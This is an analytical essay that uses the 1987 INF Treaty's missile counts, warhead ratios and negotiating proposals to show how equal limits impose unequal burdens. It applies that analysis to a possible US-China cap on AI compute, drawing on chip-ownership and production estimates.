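# Equal terms and unequal burdens in the 1987 INF Treaty, and what they suggest for a mutual cap on AI compute

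## What the INF Treaty banned and what a compute cap would limit

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, or INF Treaty, in Washington on 8 December 1987. It banned the United States and the Soviet Union from having ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, and by mid-1991 both had destroyed theirs. The ban was the same for both countries, but the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

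Similar arithmetic would apply if the United States and China ever agreed to limit AI compute, the processing capacity that developers use to train and run AI systems. The United States has much more compute than China, so the same cap on both would burden it more. In 1987, by contrast, the Soviet Union was the side with more missiles.

### The missiles

The dispute began with the SS-20, a Soviet ballistic missile that replaced two older types, the SS-4 and the SS-5. The older missiles carried one warhead each, took a long time to fuel and were mostly immobile. The SS-20 burned solid fuel, carried three warheads about 5,000 kilometers and had a mobile launcher that crews could hide until firing. According to *The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces* (Bohlen, Burns and colleagues, 2012), a Brookings Institution history, it could strike most Western European capitals from deep inside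 the Soviet Union. It could also strike China, Japan and South Korea from bases further east. Alaska is the only part of the United States that the U.S. Department of Defense lists as within its range.

The United States had nothing comparable in Europe, so it adapted two existing designs. The Army was already improving the Pershing IA, a ballistic missile with a range of about 800 kilometers that was based in West Germany. Engineers extended the range of the new version, the Pershing II, to about 1,800 kilometers, enough to reach the western edge of Moscow from West Germany. (Soviet negotiators insisted that its range was 2,400 kilometers, which would have put the whole city in range.) The other weapon was the ground-launched cruise missile, or GLCM, a version of the Navy's Tomahawk launched from a truck. It was a small pilotless aircraft that flew more slowly than a ballistic missile but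 farther than the Pershing II, and it was very accurate and hard to detect and intercept.

Each of these American missiles carried a single warhead. NATO planned to deploy 572 of them, with 108 Pershing IIs in West Germany and 464 cruise missiles in countries that included Britain, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands. Each cruise missile launcher held four missiles.

Even a one-for-one trade of missiles would not have been like for like, because geography matters as much as the counts. An SS-20 threatened America's allies but very little of America, whereas a Pershing II in West Germany threatened the Soviet Union itself.

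### From the SS-20 to the end of the treaty

The Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20 in early 1977, according to *INF Treaty*, a reference page by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit. Late that year Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, warned that the Soviet advantage in Europe was growing just as Washington and Moscow were about to agree to parity in their intercontinental weapons. NATO responded in December 1979 with its "dual-track" decision, under which the United States would offer to negotiate and would deploy its 572 missiles from late 1983 unless negotiations had made them unnecessary.

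Formal talks opened in Geneva on 30 November 1981. Shortly before, Reagan had announced the zero option, under which the United States would cancel its planned deployment of Pershing II and cruise missiles if the Soviet Union dismantled all its SS-4s, SS-5s and SS-20s, which were already in the field. Most analysts thought the proposal had no chance, and the Soviet delegation rejected it at once. Two years of meetings produced almost nothing. The first cruise missiles arrived in Britain and the first Pershing IIs in West Germany in late 1983, and on 23 November the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks.

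Negotiations resumed in March 1985, the month Gorbachev took office. At Reykjavik in October 1986, he and Reagan agreed on equal global ceilings of 100 warheads, with none in Europe. In July 1987 Gorbachev accepted a "double global zero", which removed both the intermediate-range missiles and a shorter-range class worldwide. He and Reagan signed the treaty that December, and it entered into force on 1 June 1988. The two countries finished destroying the missiles within the treaty's three-year deadline, some months before the Soviet Union dissolved.

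Russia and other successor states inherited the Soviet obligations. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of violating the treaty with a new ground-launched cruise missile. Russia denied the charge and made accusations of its own. The treaty ended on 2 August 2019, when the United States withdrew.

### What each party had to do

Article I of the INF Treaty requires each party to eliminate its intermediate-range and shorter-range missiles and not to have such systems afterwards (Reagan Library, 1987). Article II defines intermediate-range missiles as ground-launched missiles with a range above 1,000 and up to 5,500 kilometers, and shorter-range missiles as those with a range from 500 to 1,000 kilometers.

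Article IV gave each party three years from entry into force to eliminate, in two phases, all its intermediate-range missiles, their launchers, and a listed set of support structures and equipment. Article V gave each party 18 months to eliminate its shorter-range missiles, their launchers, and their support equipment. Article VI prevented replacement by banning both parties from producing or flight-testing missiles of either class.

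The treaty imposes these duties on "each Party" in the same words. Article III lists each country's existing missile types separately. The American types were the Pershing II, the cruise missile and the Pershing IA. The Soviet types were the SS-20, the SS-4, the SS-5 and two shorter-range missiles, the SS-12 and the SS-23.

The treaty's core obligation required each country to eliminate "all" the missiles it covered, without stating a number. The number depended on how many each country owned, which the two governments recorded as of 1 November 1987 in an annex, the Memorandum of Understanding. The same duty therefore required more of the country with the larger inventory. Bohlen and colleagues put the combined total at 2,692 missiles, of which 1,846 were Soviet and 846 American, so Moscow gave up more than two missiles for each one that Washington gave up.

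### Four things that "equal" can mean

Both governments asked for equality throughout the talks, but they meant different things by it. One principle NATO adopted in 1979 was that limits should take the form of "de jure equality, both in ceilings and in rights". This meant that if the Soviet Union kept some number of SS-20s, the United States must be free to field a matching force, even if it chose not to. In the autumn of 1983 the Soviet side offered what it called "equal reductions", in which it would cut 572 warheads from its force if the United States gave up its planned 572. This would have left the United States with no such missiles in Europe, while the Soviet Union kept the rest of its force.

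It helps to separate four meanings:

- Equal rights: both parties have the same permissions and the same prohibitions.
- Equal final levels: both parties end up holding the same number.
- Equal reductions: both parties remove the same number of units.
- Equal percentages: both parties remove the same share of what they started with.

When two parties start with the same holdings, the same deal can leave them at equal levels, cut equal amounts and cut equal percentages. If they start with different holdings, such as 10 units for party A and 4 for party B, no deal can do all three.

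| Rule | A ends with | B ends with | A gives up | B gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rights: each may hold up to 10 | 10 | 4, or up to 10 if it builds | 0 | 0 |
| Equal final levels: 2 each | 2 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Equal reductions: 2 each | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Equal percentages: half each | 5 | 2 | 5 | 2 |

In each of the last three rows, B gives up 2 units and keeps 2, while A keeps 2, 8 or 5, depending on which kind of equality the negotiators meant. Agreeing to "an equal deal" therefore commits a government in A's position to almost nothing definite.

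Any equal final level at or below B's starting point requires A to give up 6 units more than B, which is the initial gap between them. Equal reductions keep that gap but increase A's relative lead, here from two and a half times B's holdings to four times. Equal percentage cuts shrink the gap but keep the ratio at two and a half. A freeze, which bars both parties from adding anything, also preserves the ratio as long as neither reduces its holdings, and it requires neither to give up anything it already has.

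An equal ceiling can also fall between the two starting points, in which case the same rule burdens only one party at present. If the ceiling is 6, A must give up 4 units, while B gives up none and may add 2.

The INF Treaty avoided most of these conflicts because it set the limit at zero. Both parties had to remove 100 percent of the banned missiles, so they reached the same final level, and they had the same rights under the ban. The treaty was therefore equal in three of the four senses. It was unequal only in the number of missiles each side destroyed, with the Soviet Union destroying 1,000 more because its inventory was that much larger. A limit on AI compute would almost certainly be above zero, since the same chips do a great deal of ordinary commercial work. Its drafters would have to choose between equal levels and equal percentages, a choice the final terms of 1987 did not require.

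### AI compute and two ways to cap it

Compute comes from specialized chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centers. Analysts usually measure a country's supply in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a widely used AI chip) that would give the same performance. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, a November 2026 article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates that data centers abroad supply about a fifth of China's AI compute, and about a third of what Chinese developers can use to train their most advanced models, or roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. These figures are rough. In April, ChinaTalk had put the overseas share of all Chinese compute at more than a third, and it got the lower number with a new model.

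People who want to limit AI are drawn to compute because large models need so much of it. Developers build a model's basic abilities in pretraining, which takes a great deal of computing power, and then refine the model in post-training. When a developer loses access to chips, its next large model should arrive later. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) cites a person familiar with the Chinese developer Moonshot, who said its major releases could go from about six months apart to more than a year apart if it lost all its overseas computing power.

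That is one unnamed person's forecast, and compute is only one of the things that make a model better. Moonshot attributes the improvement in its Kimi K3 model to architectural changes. American companies accuse it and other Chinese developers of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Both methods get more out of a given amount of compute, so nobody can say with confidence how much a cap would slow development.

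Chips also suit a treaty because they are physical objects that a government can count in a building, whereas software can be copied endlessly at almost no cost. The United States already regulates access to computing power by number of chips. Under a US regulation that took effect on 19 November 2026, a supplier needs a license to send chips to a data center abroad if that center gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. This is an export control, which one country places on another's supply, while a compute cap here means a maximum that both countries accept for themselves.

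Such a cap could apply to either of two quantities. A stock cap would set a maximum number of H100-equivalents for each country. A training-run cap would set a maximum amount of computation for any single model's training, which engineers count in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. The two are related by a simple product:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of that peak in actual use × seconds of training

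An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second in the number formats common in training. If a developer trains on 100,000 of them for 100 days at 40 percent of that rate, the run uses about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Training for 200 days on the same chips doubles the total. A stock cap therefore limits how fast a country can compute, but a developer can still complete a very large run under it by training for longer.

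A cap on training runs would set the same maximum run size for both countries but leave the difference in their total computing capacity. If the cap were 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a country with a million H100s could carry out ten runs of that size side by side in the time a country with 100,000 needs for one. It could also use its spare chips to serve finished models to many more users.

The INF Treaty restricted both things and activities. Article IV removed existing missiles, which is close to what a stock cap below current holdings would do to chips. Article VI banned flight tests, which resembles a training-run cap because both restrict an activity. An equal stock cap set below American holdings would require the United States to shut down, sell or destroy chips that companies have already paid for. Under an equal training-run cap, both countries would keep their chips, and the burden would fall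 on whoever would otherwise have trained the largest models, presumably mostly American companies for now.

A freeze on chips, or an equal percentage cut on both sides, would preserve the American lead. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing will not accept a deal to pace AI development if it puts China permanently in second place. If he is right, China is least likely to sign the rules that are easiest on the United States.

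By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set "joint guardrails", but they had not agreed to limit compute. Berkowitz (2026) reported the dialogue in September in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The guardrails had no published details when KJZZ covered them in November in *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

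## Measuring what each side gives up

The usual figure for the INF Treaty's imbalance is 1,846 Soviet missiles against 846 American, or about 2.2 to 1. Other counts of the same weapons range from near equality to almost 6 to 1, and by one of them the United States gave up more. Estimates of American and Chinese compute also vary severalfold depending on the unit, so the drafters of an equal limit would have to agree on what to count before they negotiate the amount.

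### The missiles, type by type

The two governments recorded their holdings base by base in the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of the Data Base* (1987). The table sorts the memorandum's totals by missile type. The last column shows what each country had destroyed by 1991, according to the National Security Archive (2019), an American group that publishes declassified documents.

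| | Deployed | Non-deployed | Total, 1 November 1987 | Destroyed by 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SS-20 | 405 | 245 | 650 | – |
| SS-4 | 65 | 105 | 170 | – |
| SS-5 | 0 | 6 | 6 | – |
| SSC-X-4 | 0 | 84 | 84 | – |
| All Soviet intermediate-range | 470 | 440 | 910 | 889 |
| SS-12 | 220 | 506 | 726 | 718 |
| SS-23 | 167 | 33 | 200 | 239 |
| All Soviet shorter-range | 387 | 539 | 926 | 957 |
| Pershing II | 120 | 127 | 247 | – |
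| US cruise missile (GLCM) | 309 | 133 | 442 | – |
| All US intermediate-range | 429 | 260 | 689 | 677 |
| Pershing IA (all US shorter-range) | 0 | 170 | 170 | 169 |

Published starting totals for Soviet missiles differ by 84. The memorandum's summary lists 826 intermediate-range and 926 shorter-range missiles, 1,752 in all. A separate part of the memorandum, for missiles that had been tested but never deployed, lists 84 SSC-X-4 ground-launched cruise missiles, all stored at Jelgava, in Latvia. Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty* includes them and gives a total of 1,836. This is the better baseline because the treaty required the Soviet Union to destroy the SSC-X-4s too. They also help explain how it could destroy 889 intermediate-range missiles when the summary listed only 826.

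There is a smaller discrepancy on the American side. The Federation of American Scientists' copy of the memorandum gives 178 shorter-range missiles in the summary, but its entries for individual sites add up to 170, which is also Richter's figure. (His combined total of 2,619 missiles for both countries seems to rest on the 178 all the same, since 689, 178, 826 and 926 make exactly that.)

Holdings also changed after the date of the count. A plant at Votkinsk had 36 SS-20s "in various stages of manufacture" that day, and both governments updated their data once the treaty was in force. The overall ratio changes little. It is 2.0 to 1 without the SSC-X-4s, 2.1 to 1 with them, and 2.2 to 1 in the final figures.

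The split between the two range classes matters much more. Of the 1,000 extra missiles that the Soviet Union destroyed, 788 came from the shorter-range class, the second half of the "double zero". Among intermediate-range missiles, which the talks had been about from the start, the ratio of Soviet to American missiles destroyed was only 1.3 to 1.

### Warheads, launchers, sites and age

Military planners care most about missiles that are ready to fire. On 1 November 1987 the Soviet Union had 470 deployed intermediate-range missiles and the United States had 429, which is close to parity. The American number includes spares kept at the bases. For example, it includes 120 Pershing IIs in West Germany, although NATO had announced 108. Richter notes that the higher figure worried some members of the West German government.

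The two sides had deployed nearly equal numbers of missiles, but the Soviet missiles could deliver about three times as many warheads because only the SS-20 carried three. The 405 deployed SS-20s and 65 SS-4s could deliver 1,280 warheads, and the American missiles could deliver 429. These totals measure the delivery capacity each side lost. The treaty required both countries to remove the nuclear warheads before destroying the missiles, but not to dismantle the warheads.

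Counting launchers gives a third result for the same deployed forces: 484 Soviet and 224 American, or 2.2 to 1. (The Federation of American Scientists' copy has 214 in its summary, but its figures for each base add up to 224.) The American count is low because each cruise missile launcher held four missiles, while each SS-20 launcher held one. In all, the treaty covered 851 Soviet and 293 American launchers, including those in storage and those for shorter-range missiles.

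Richter also counts sites, and finds 133 on the Soviet side and 34 on the American (his breakdown by country adds up to 33). The ratio of almost 4 to 1 reflects how each army spread out its weapons more than what the weapons could do. A typical SS-20 base had six or nine missiles, while Greenham Common, in England, had 101. The site count does matter for inspection, because someone has to visit each site, and the Soviet Union had far more of them to open up.

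Counting only the newer missiles reverses the comparison. The Los Angeles Times' *The Washington Summit*, published before the treaty was ratified, gives the year each type entered service. The SS-4 dates from 1961, the SS-12 from 1967, the SS-20 from 1977 and the SS-12's successor from 1979. The SS-23, from 1985, was the only new Soviet design in the field. The American Pershing II and cruise missile began reaching Europe in late 1983, and only the stored Pershing IAs were old. Of the missiles whose types entered service in the 1980s, the United States gave up 689 and the Soviet Union 200, or 284 if the SSC-X-4s, which never entered service, are included.

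That comparison is a little unfair to Moscow, because it dates every missile from its type's first year, and the Soviet Union was still building SS-20s in 1987. But it shows that a good part of the Soviet total was equipment near the end of its life. The SS-20 was meant to replace the 176 SS-4s and SS-5s anyway, so the Soviet Union gave up less by destroying them than their number suggests.

| Measure | Soviet Union | United States | Soviet to US |
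|---|---|---|---|
| All missiles destroyed | 1,846 | 846 | 2.2 to 1 |
| Intermediate-range missiles destroyed | 889 | 677 | 1.3 to 1 |
| Shorter-range missiles destroyed | 957 | 169 | 5.7 to 1 |
| Deployed intermediate-range missiles, 1987 | 470 | 429 | 1.1 to 1 |
| Warheads those missiles could carry | 1,280 | 429 | 3.0 to 1 |
| Launchers for those missiles | 484 | 224 | 2.2 to 1 |
| Sites with missiles, launchers or equipment | 133 | 34 | 3.9 to 1 |
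| Missiles of types fielded in the 1980s | 200 | 689 | 0.3 to 1 |

These figures all come from data the two governments handed over. Outside estimates made beforehand were much less reliable. The Los Angeles Times, drawing on the Defense Department and private groups, counted 441 SS-20s and 20 SS-23s, while the memorandum lists 405 deployed SS-20s and 167 deployed SS-23s. A negotiator relying on the public estimates would have missed most of the SS-23s, the newest Soviet missiles in the deal.

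### The threat removed

None of these counts reflects where the missiles could land. All 429 deployed American missiles were at bases in Western Europe from which they could reach some Soviet territory. The treaty therefore removed 429 deployed warheads that could strike the Soviet Union, but none that could strike the United States outside Alaska.

From those figures, one can argue that Moscow gained more security than it lost, even though it destroyed more than twice as many missiles. The National Security Archive comes close to saying so. It says the American missiles were the weapons most likely to turn a local fight into a general nuclear war because their flight time to Soviet targets was very short. It adds that the Soviet military supported the treaty because Soviet leaders found these missiles the most threatening.

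Only the Pershing II had the short flight time, however, and just 120 were deployed. The other 309 deployed missiles were slower cruise missiles. The Soviet Union also remained within reach of many other American weapons, because the treaty did not cover missiles launched from ships or aircraft, or any with a range above 5,500 kilometers. Moscow gained mostly time, since the remaining weapons would generally give more warning than a Pershing II fired from West Germany.

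The Soviet Union also gained from the deployments that the treaty prevented, which no inventory could show. NATO had planned 464 cruise missiles and had only 309 at its bases in November 1987, with none yet in the Netherlands. The treaty stopped at least 155 more from arriving. When an opponent is in the middle of a build-up, preventing further deployments may be worth as much to a country as removing the weapons already in place.

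The Soviet Union gave up a large force aimed at Western Europe and Asia. Richter counts 162 SS-20s based east of the Urals to threaten China. They could carry 486 warheads, or 38 percent of the deployed intermediate-range total, so a good share of the benefit went to China, which had given up nothing. Moscow's loss was smaller than it looks, though, because the treaty did not limit its longer-range missiles, which could reach many of the same targets.

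The argument is weakest for the shorter-range class. The Soviet Union gave up 387 deployed missiles, while the United States had none deployed and destroyed a stock of Pershing IAs, almost all of it stored at a depot in Colorado. In return, the Soviet Union got a ban on any future American missiles of this kind and a separate West German promise to scrap 72 Pershing IAs of its own. This imbalance fits the National Security Archive's report that the Soviet military backed the treaty, but many in it opposed including the shorter-range weapons.

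The claim holds up well for intermediate-range missiles, if the measure is the safety of Soviet territory, but poorly for shorter-range ones. For the treaty as a whole it is probably right, but only for a government that put a high value on warning time, because minutes of warning and lost SS-23s have no common unit. This matters for anyone who uses 1987 as a precedent, because the Soviet Union gave up more missiles in exchange for removing weapons that threatened it more directly than its own threatened the United States.

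### Who owns the chips

Compute is harder to count because no government has declared its holdings and every figure is an outside estimate. The most useful estimates come from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* converts chips into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of an H100. Google's TPU v7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

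Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies a world stock of around 20 million at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that the five largest American owners (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of that stock, or about 14 million. Chinese companies held just over 5 percent, or about 1 million. The five American companies therefore owned some 14 times as much compute as all Chinese companies combined.

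The Chinese figure leaves out two large items, smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Adding the median raises China's holdings by more than half and cuts the American lead to about 8 to 1. To declare its stock honestly, the Chinese government would have to include chips imported in violation of American rules, and it may not know how many there are.

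Rented capacity is the least certain number. Cloud providers do not publish it, so the blog post *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* works out bounds from the chips that American cloud companies own and from what American AI developers already rent. It concludes that Chinese companies could be using between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. A study by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the number at about 1 million in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a summary on the Russian trade site ServerNews. The 2026 figure is close to the 1.2 million that ChinaTalk gave in November. Both estimates may soon be out of date if the American licensing rule that took effect that month works as intended.

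Estimates of everything Chinese developers can use, wherever it is, are correspondingly higher:

- ChinaTalk had one analyst count chips and another count workloads without sharing results. The first got 2.7 million H100-equivalents, including Western cloud access, and the second, in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, got 2.8 million. The second analyst warns that the two could be wrong in ways that happen to match.
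- The Institute for Progress, again as ServerNews reports it, has 4.6 million now and expects 8.8 million in 2027. It includes domestic chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign cloud services.

The 4.6 million figure is more than four times the 1 million figure. Part of the gap is real growth during 2026, and part is the difference between owning a chip and using one. Rented chips can also be counted twice. When a Chinese company rents a server from an American cloud provider, the same chip is American by owner and Chinese by user. If a cap assigned that chip to the United States and the provider shut it down to comply, China would lose compute while the United States got credit for the cut.

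A third approach is to measure compute by location. Using customs records, Epoch AI estimates that 72 percent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. That ratio, about 7 to 1, is half the ratio for ownership. Epoch AI's earlier survey of large clusters, from May 2025, put the US share at about three-quarters and China's at 15 percent, or 5 to 1. Location is easier to inspect than ownership or use, but it does not show who benefits. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* notes the same limitation in its own data, since many of the systems it lists are open to remote customers.

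The American developer OpenAI had access to more compute than Chinese companies owned in total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025, nearly all rented from cloud companies and split about evenly between research and serving customers.

### What each country adds in a year

McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who worked on AI policy toward China in the Biden White House, offers a starker comparison in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. McGuire writes that China will produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American firms this year, a ratio of 1 to 50. The figure covers a year's output of new chips, and treating it as China's share of existing compute would overstate the American lead several times. McGuire uses it to argue for tighter export controls.

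Other estimates of output are similar. A report by Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, against 5.9 million for Nvidia. Nvidia's lead is about 4 to 1 in number of chips but 26 to 1 in computing power (23 million H100-equivalents against 880,000), because its chips are far more powerful. Huawei's share of computing power is a little under 4 percent, or 6 percent at the edge of Epoch's confidence intervals. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an earlier Council on Foreign Relations analysis, also put the share at 4 percent for 2026, on the deliberately generous assumption that Huawei would make two million chips.

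The gap between 2 and 4 percent probably comes from what each source compares. Epoch AI compares one Chinese company with one American company, while McGuire includes all American firms, and some of the others are now very large. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped Google chips worth 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That is more than twice what Huawei will make all year.

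China's share of the world's AI compute is larger than its share of AI chip output because it buys, smuggles and rents foreign chips. Its own production also depends on foreign parts, above all high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of foreign memory in 2026, and thinks Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028 if it had only Chinese-made memory. American output also depends on a foreign company, because Nvidia relies on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make its chips. Nvidia sells those chips all over the world, so not all of its 23 million H100-equivalents will end up in American data centers.

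Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that cites Epoch's import data, reports that the United States received 60 to 63 percent of new AI compute in each year from 2022 to 2024, 72 percent in 2025 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026. It also puts China's share at 18 percent of the chips but less than 10 percent of the computing power. China would therefore look almost twice as well supplied under a cap that counted chips as under one that counted operations.

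| Measure | China | United States | US to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute owned, end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | about 1 million H100-equivalents | about 14 million (five companies) | 14 to 1 |
| Compute supplied since 2022, by location (Epoch AI) | about 10% of world | 72% of world | 7 to 1 |
| Chips made in 2026 (Epoch AI) | 1.5 million (Huawei) | 5.9 million (Nvidia) | 4 to 1 |
| Compute made in 2026 (Epoch AI) | 880,000 H100-equivalents (Huawei) | 23 million (Nvidia) | 26 to 1 |
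| Compute made in 2026 (McGuire) | about 2% of US firms' output | – | 50 to 1 |

In the missile case, a Soviet negotiator could find measures on which the United States gave up as much or more. An American negotiator who wanted to show that an equal compute limit was fair would find no such measure. The United States has more on every measure, by ratios ranging from 4 to 1 to 50 to 1.

The baseline date also matters far more for chips than for missiles. Between the November 1987 count and the end of destruction, the Soviet total rose by 10 missiles and the American total fell by 13, but Nvidia's output for 2026 alone is larger than the world stock of chips at the end of 2025. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The INF Treaty entered into force seven months after the date of its data. At the current pace, the computing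 power sold each quarter would grow by about 70 percent in that time, and a ceiling that looked generous at signing could already bind when the treaty took effect.

### What the unit misses

H100-equivalents measure peak arithmetic, which is a fair guide to training but a poorer one to inference, the running of finished models. Inference depends heavily on memory and on how fast chips exchange data. Epoch has built a separate index for it, based on AI agents that handle long documents. Between mid-2025 and mid-2026, the world's capacity on this index grew 4.6 times, while peak 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times.

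Most of the difference comes from Nvidia's newest chips. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) that Nvidia's Blackwell family provides half of the world's peak compute but 73 percent of its inference capacity. One GB300, a Blackwell chip, counts as eight older H200s. If most Blackwell chips are American-owned, as the ownership figures suggest, the American lead in running models is wider than the lead in H100-equivalents. However, in a test with the Kimi K3 model, the GB300 reached only about half the throughput that the index predicts.

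The choice of unit can greatly change how Huawei's chips compare with Nvidia's. Nvidia's B300 has almost seven times the peak arithmetic performance of Huawei's Ascend 950DT at 4-bit precision. Epoch AI estimates that the B300 costs about twice as much, which reduces its advantage to 3.4 times per dollar, and the two chips may offer equal memory bandwidth per dollar. Nvidia's software, however, is more mature and gets more out of each chip. Chinese and American delegations would therefore have good technical reasons to ask for different units.

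The number of chips sold can also differ from the number in use. Epoch AI counts most chips when the seller books the revenue, which can be weeks or months before they run in a data center, and it leaves out unsold inventory. The INF memorandum dealt with the same problem by listing deployed and non-deployed missiles separately, and it included an entry for missiles in transit.

The threat removed is even harder to measure. Analysts could use a missile's range to work out whose territory it could reach, but a data center in Tennessee or Inner Mongolia can support an operation against any country. The nearest substitute is the lead in AI capability that compute makes possible, which looks much smaller than the lead in chips. ServerNews reports that the Institute for Progress estimates the United States has about 16 times as much training compute as China, but finds Chinese models only about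 six and a half months behind. McGuire puts the gap between models at eight months.

(The sixteenfold figure must cover only part of the total. Sixteen times China's 4.6 million H100-equivalents would be 74 million. The estimated stock at the end of 2025 and Nvidia's entire 2026 output add up to about 43 million.)

The Institute for Progress names distillation as a main reason for the narrow gap. If that is right, American chips also help China indirectly, because stronger American models give Chinese developers better outputs to train on. A cut in American compute would then remove less of the American lead than one would expect from the number of chips removed. To illustrate roughly, suppose the lead shrank by the same amount each time the ratio of compute halved. A 16-to-1 ratio takes four halvings to reach parity, so halving American compute would shorten a lead of six and a half months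 by less than two months. Nobody has shown that the relation is that regular, but the example suggests that under any compute deal modeled on the 1987 treaty, the United States could shut down millions of chips and China might not feel much safer.

### What to tabulate before proposing a limit

The INF memorandum is a good model for the groundwork. It fixed one date, listed every site, described each type in physical detail and kept weapons in use apart from weapons in storage. For compute, a negotiator would need at least the following for each country:

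- The number of chips of each type, with peak performance at a stated precision, and separate lines for chips in operation, in storage and on order.
- The owner, the location and the main user of each large cluster, with a rule that assigns every rented chip to one country only.
- Expected additions for each year of the agreement, divided into domestic production, legal imports and foreign rental. Smuggled chips need a line of their own, with a range instead of a single number.
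- Inference capacity beside H100-equivalents, since a limit could leave one unchanged and cut the other deeply.
- The age and replacement cost of the chips that would have to go. Scrapping old H100s is closer to scrapping SS-4s than to scrapping Pershing IIs.
- What the other side could no longer do once those chips were gone, described in terms that its own military would accept.

With those rows filled in, the negotiator can apply a proposed rule to each one and see what each side gives up. If the same side gives up more in every row, as it probably would with compute, no choice of unit will make the deal look balanced, and the compensation will have to be something not listed in the table.

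## Setting the level of an equal limit

Once two governments have agreed on a unit, they have to agree on a number. If the number is the same for both, a short formula gives the cut each must make. Suppose one side holds A units, the other holds B, and the equal ceiling is C:

first side's cut = max(0, A − C)

second side's cut = max(0, B − C)

Each side must give up whatever it holds above the ceiling. Suppose the larger side holds A units, the smaller side holds B, and the ceiling is C. If C is at or above A, neither side cuts. If C is between B and A, only the larger side cuts. Once C falls below B, both sides cut, and each further reduction takes the same number of units from each. The larger side's extra burden therefore grows until the ceiling reaches B, then stays at A − B for every lower ceiling, including zero.

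As shares of holdings, however, the cuts are 1 − C/A and 1 − C/B when C is below both holdings. Because A is larger than B, C/A is smaller than C/B for any positive C, so the larger side gives up a larger share as well as more units. The shares are equal only at C = 0, where both are 100 percent. The government with the larger force can therefore describe zero to its public as an equal sacrifice, but not any positive ceiling that forces it to cut.

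In November 1987, the deployed intermediate-range missiles could carry 1,280 Soviet and 429 American warheads. A ceiling of 100 warheads per side would have cut the Soviet force by 1,180 and the American force by 329, or 92 and 77 percent. The treaty's limit of zero cut them by 1,280 and 429. Under either limit, the Soviet Union gives up 851 more warheads than the United States, because going from 100 to zero takes another 100 from each side.

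### The INF proposals, 1981 to 1987

The table applies the main proposals to the forces of November 1987 so that they can be compared on a single baseline. The negotiators were dealing with different forces, since the United States had no such missiles in Europe until late 1983. The launcher rows count the 243 SS-20s west of the Urals and leave out the SS-4s, which the SS-20 was replacing. For the American side, they use the total of 214 deployed launchers given in the summary of the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of the Data Base*. The memorandum's entries for each base add up to 10 more, probably because the entry for Wüschheim, in West Germany, misprints 21 launchers as 31.

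| Proposal | Limit on each side | Soviet cut | US cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero option, 1981 | 0 warheads | 1,280 (100%) | 429 (100%) |
| "Walk in the woods", 1982 | 75 launchers in Europe | 168 (69%) | 139 (65%) |
| US interim offer, early 1983 | 450 warheads | 830 (65%) | 0 |
| US offer, autumn 1983 | 420 warheads | 860 (67%) | 9 (2%) |
| Soviet offer, autumn 1983 | 572 warheads fewer | 572 (45%) | 429 (100%) |
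| US offer, late 1985 | 140 launchers in Europe | 103 (42%) | 74 (35%) |
| Reykjavik, 1986 | 100 warheads | 1,180 (92%) | 329 (77%) |
| Double zero, July 1987 | 0 warheads, 0 shorter-range missiles | 1,280 (100%), plus 387 missiles | 429 (100%) |

The 1981 zero option would have removed every Soviet missile in the class but no American ones, because the United States had not yet deployed any. Its side of the bargain was to give up the 572 missiles it planned to deploy. According to Bohlen and colleagues, neither government seriously expected zero at the start, and NATO's original aim was the lowest possible equal limits. The Soviet delegation responded by proposing an equal ceiling of 600 missiles and aircraft on each side in Europe by 1985 and 300 by 1990. The Soviets counted British and French weapons toward the American total, which left no room for the planned American missiles.

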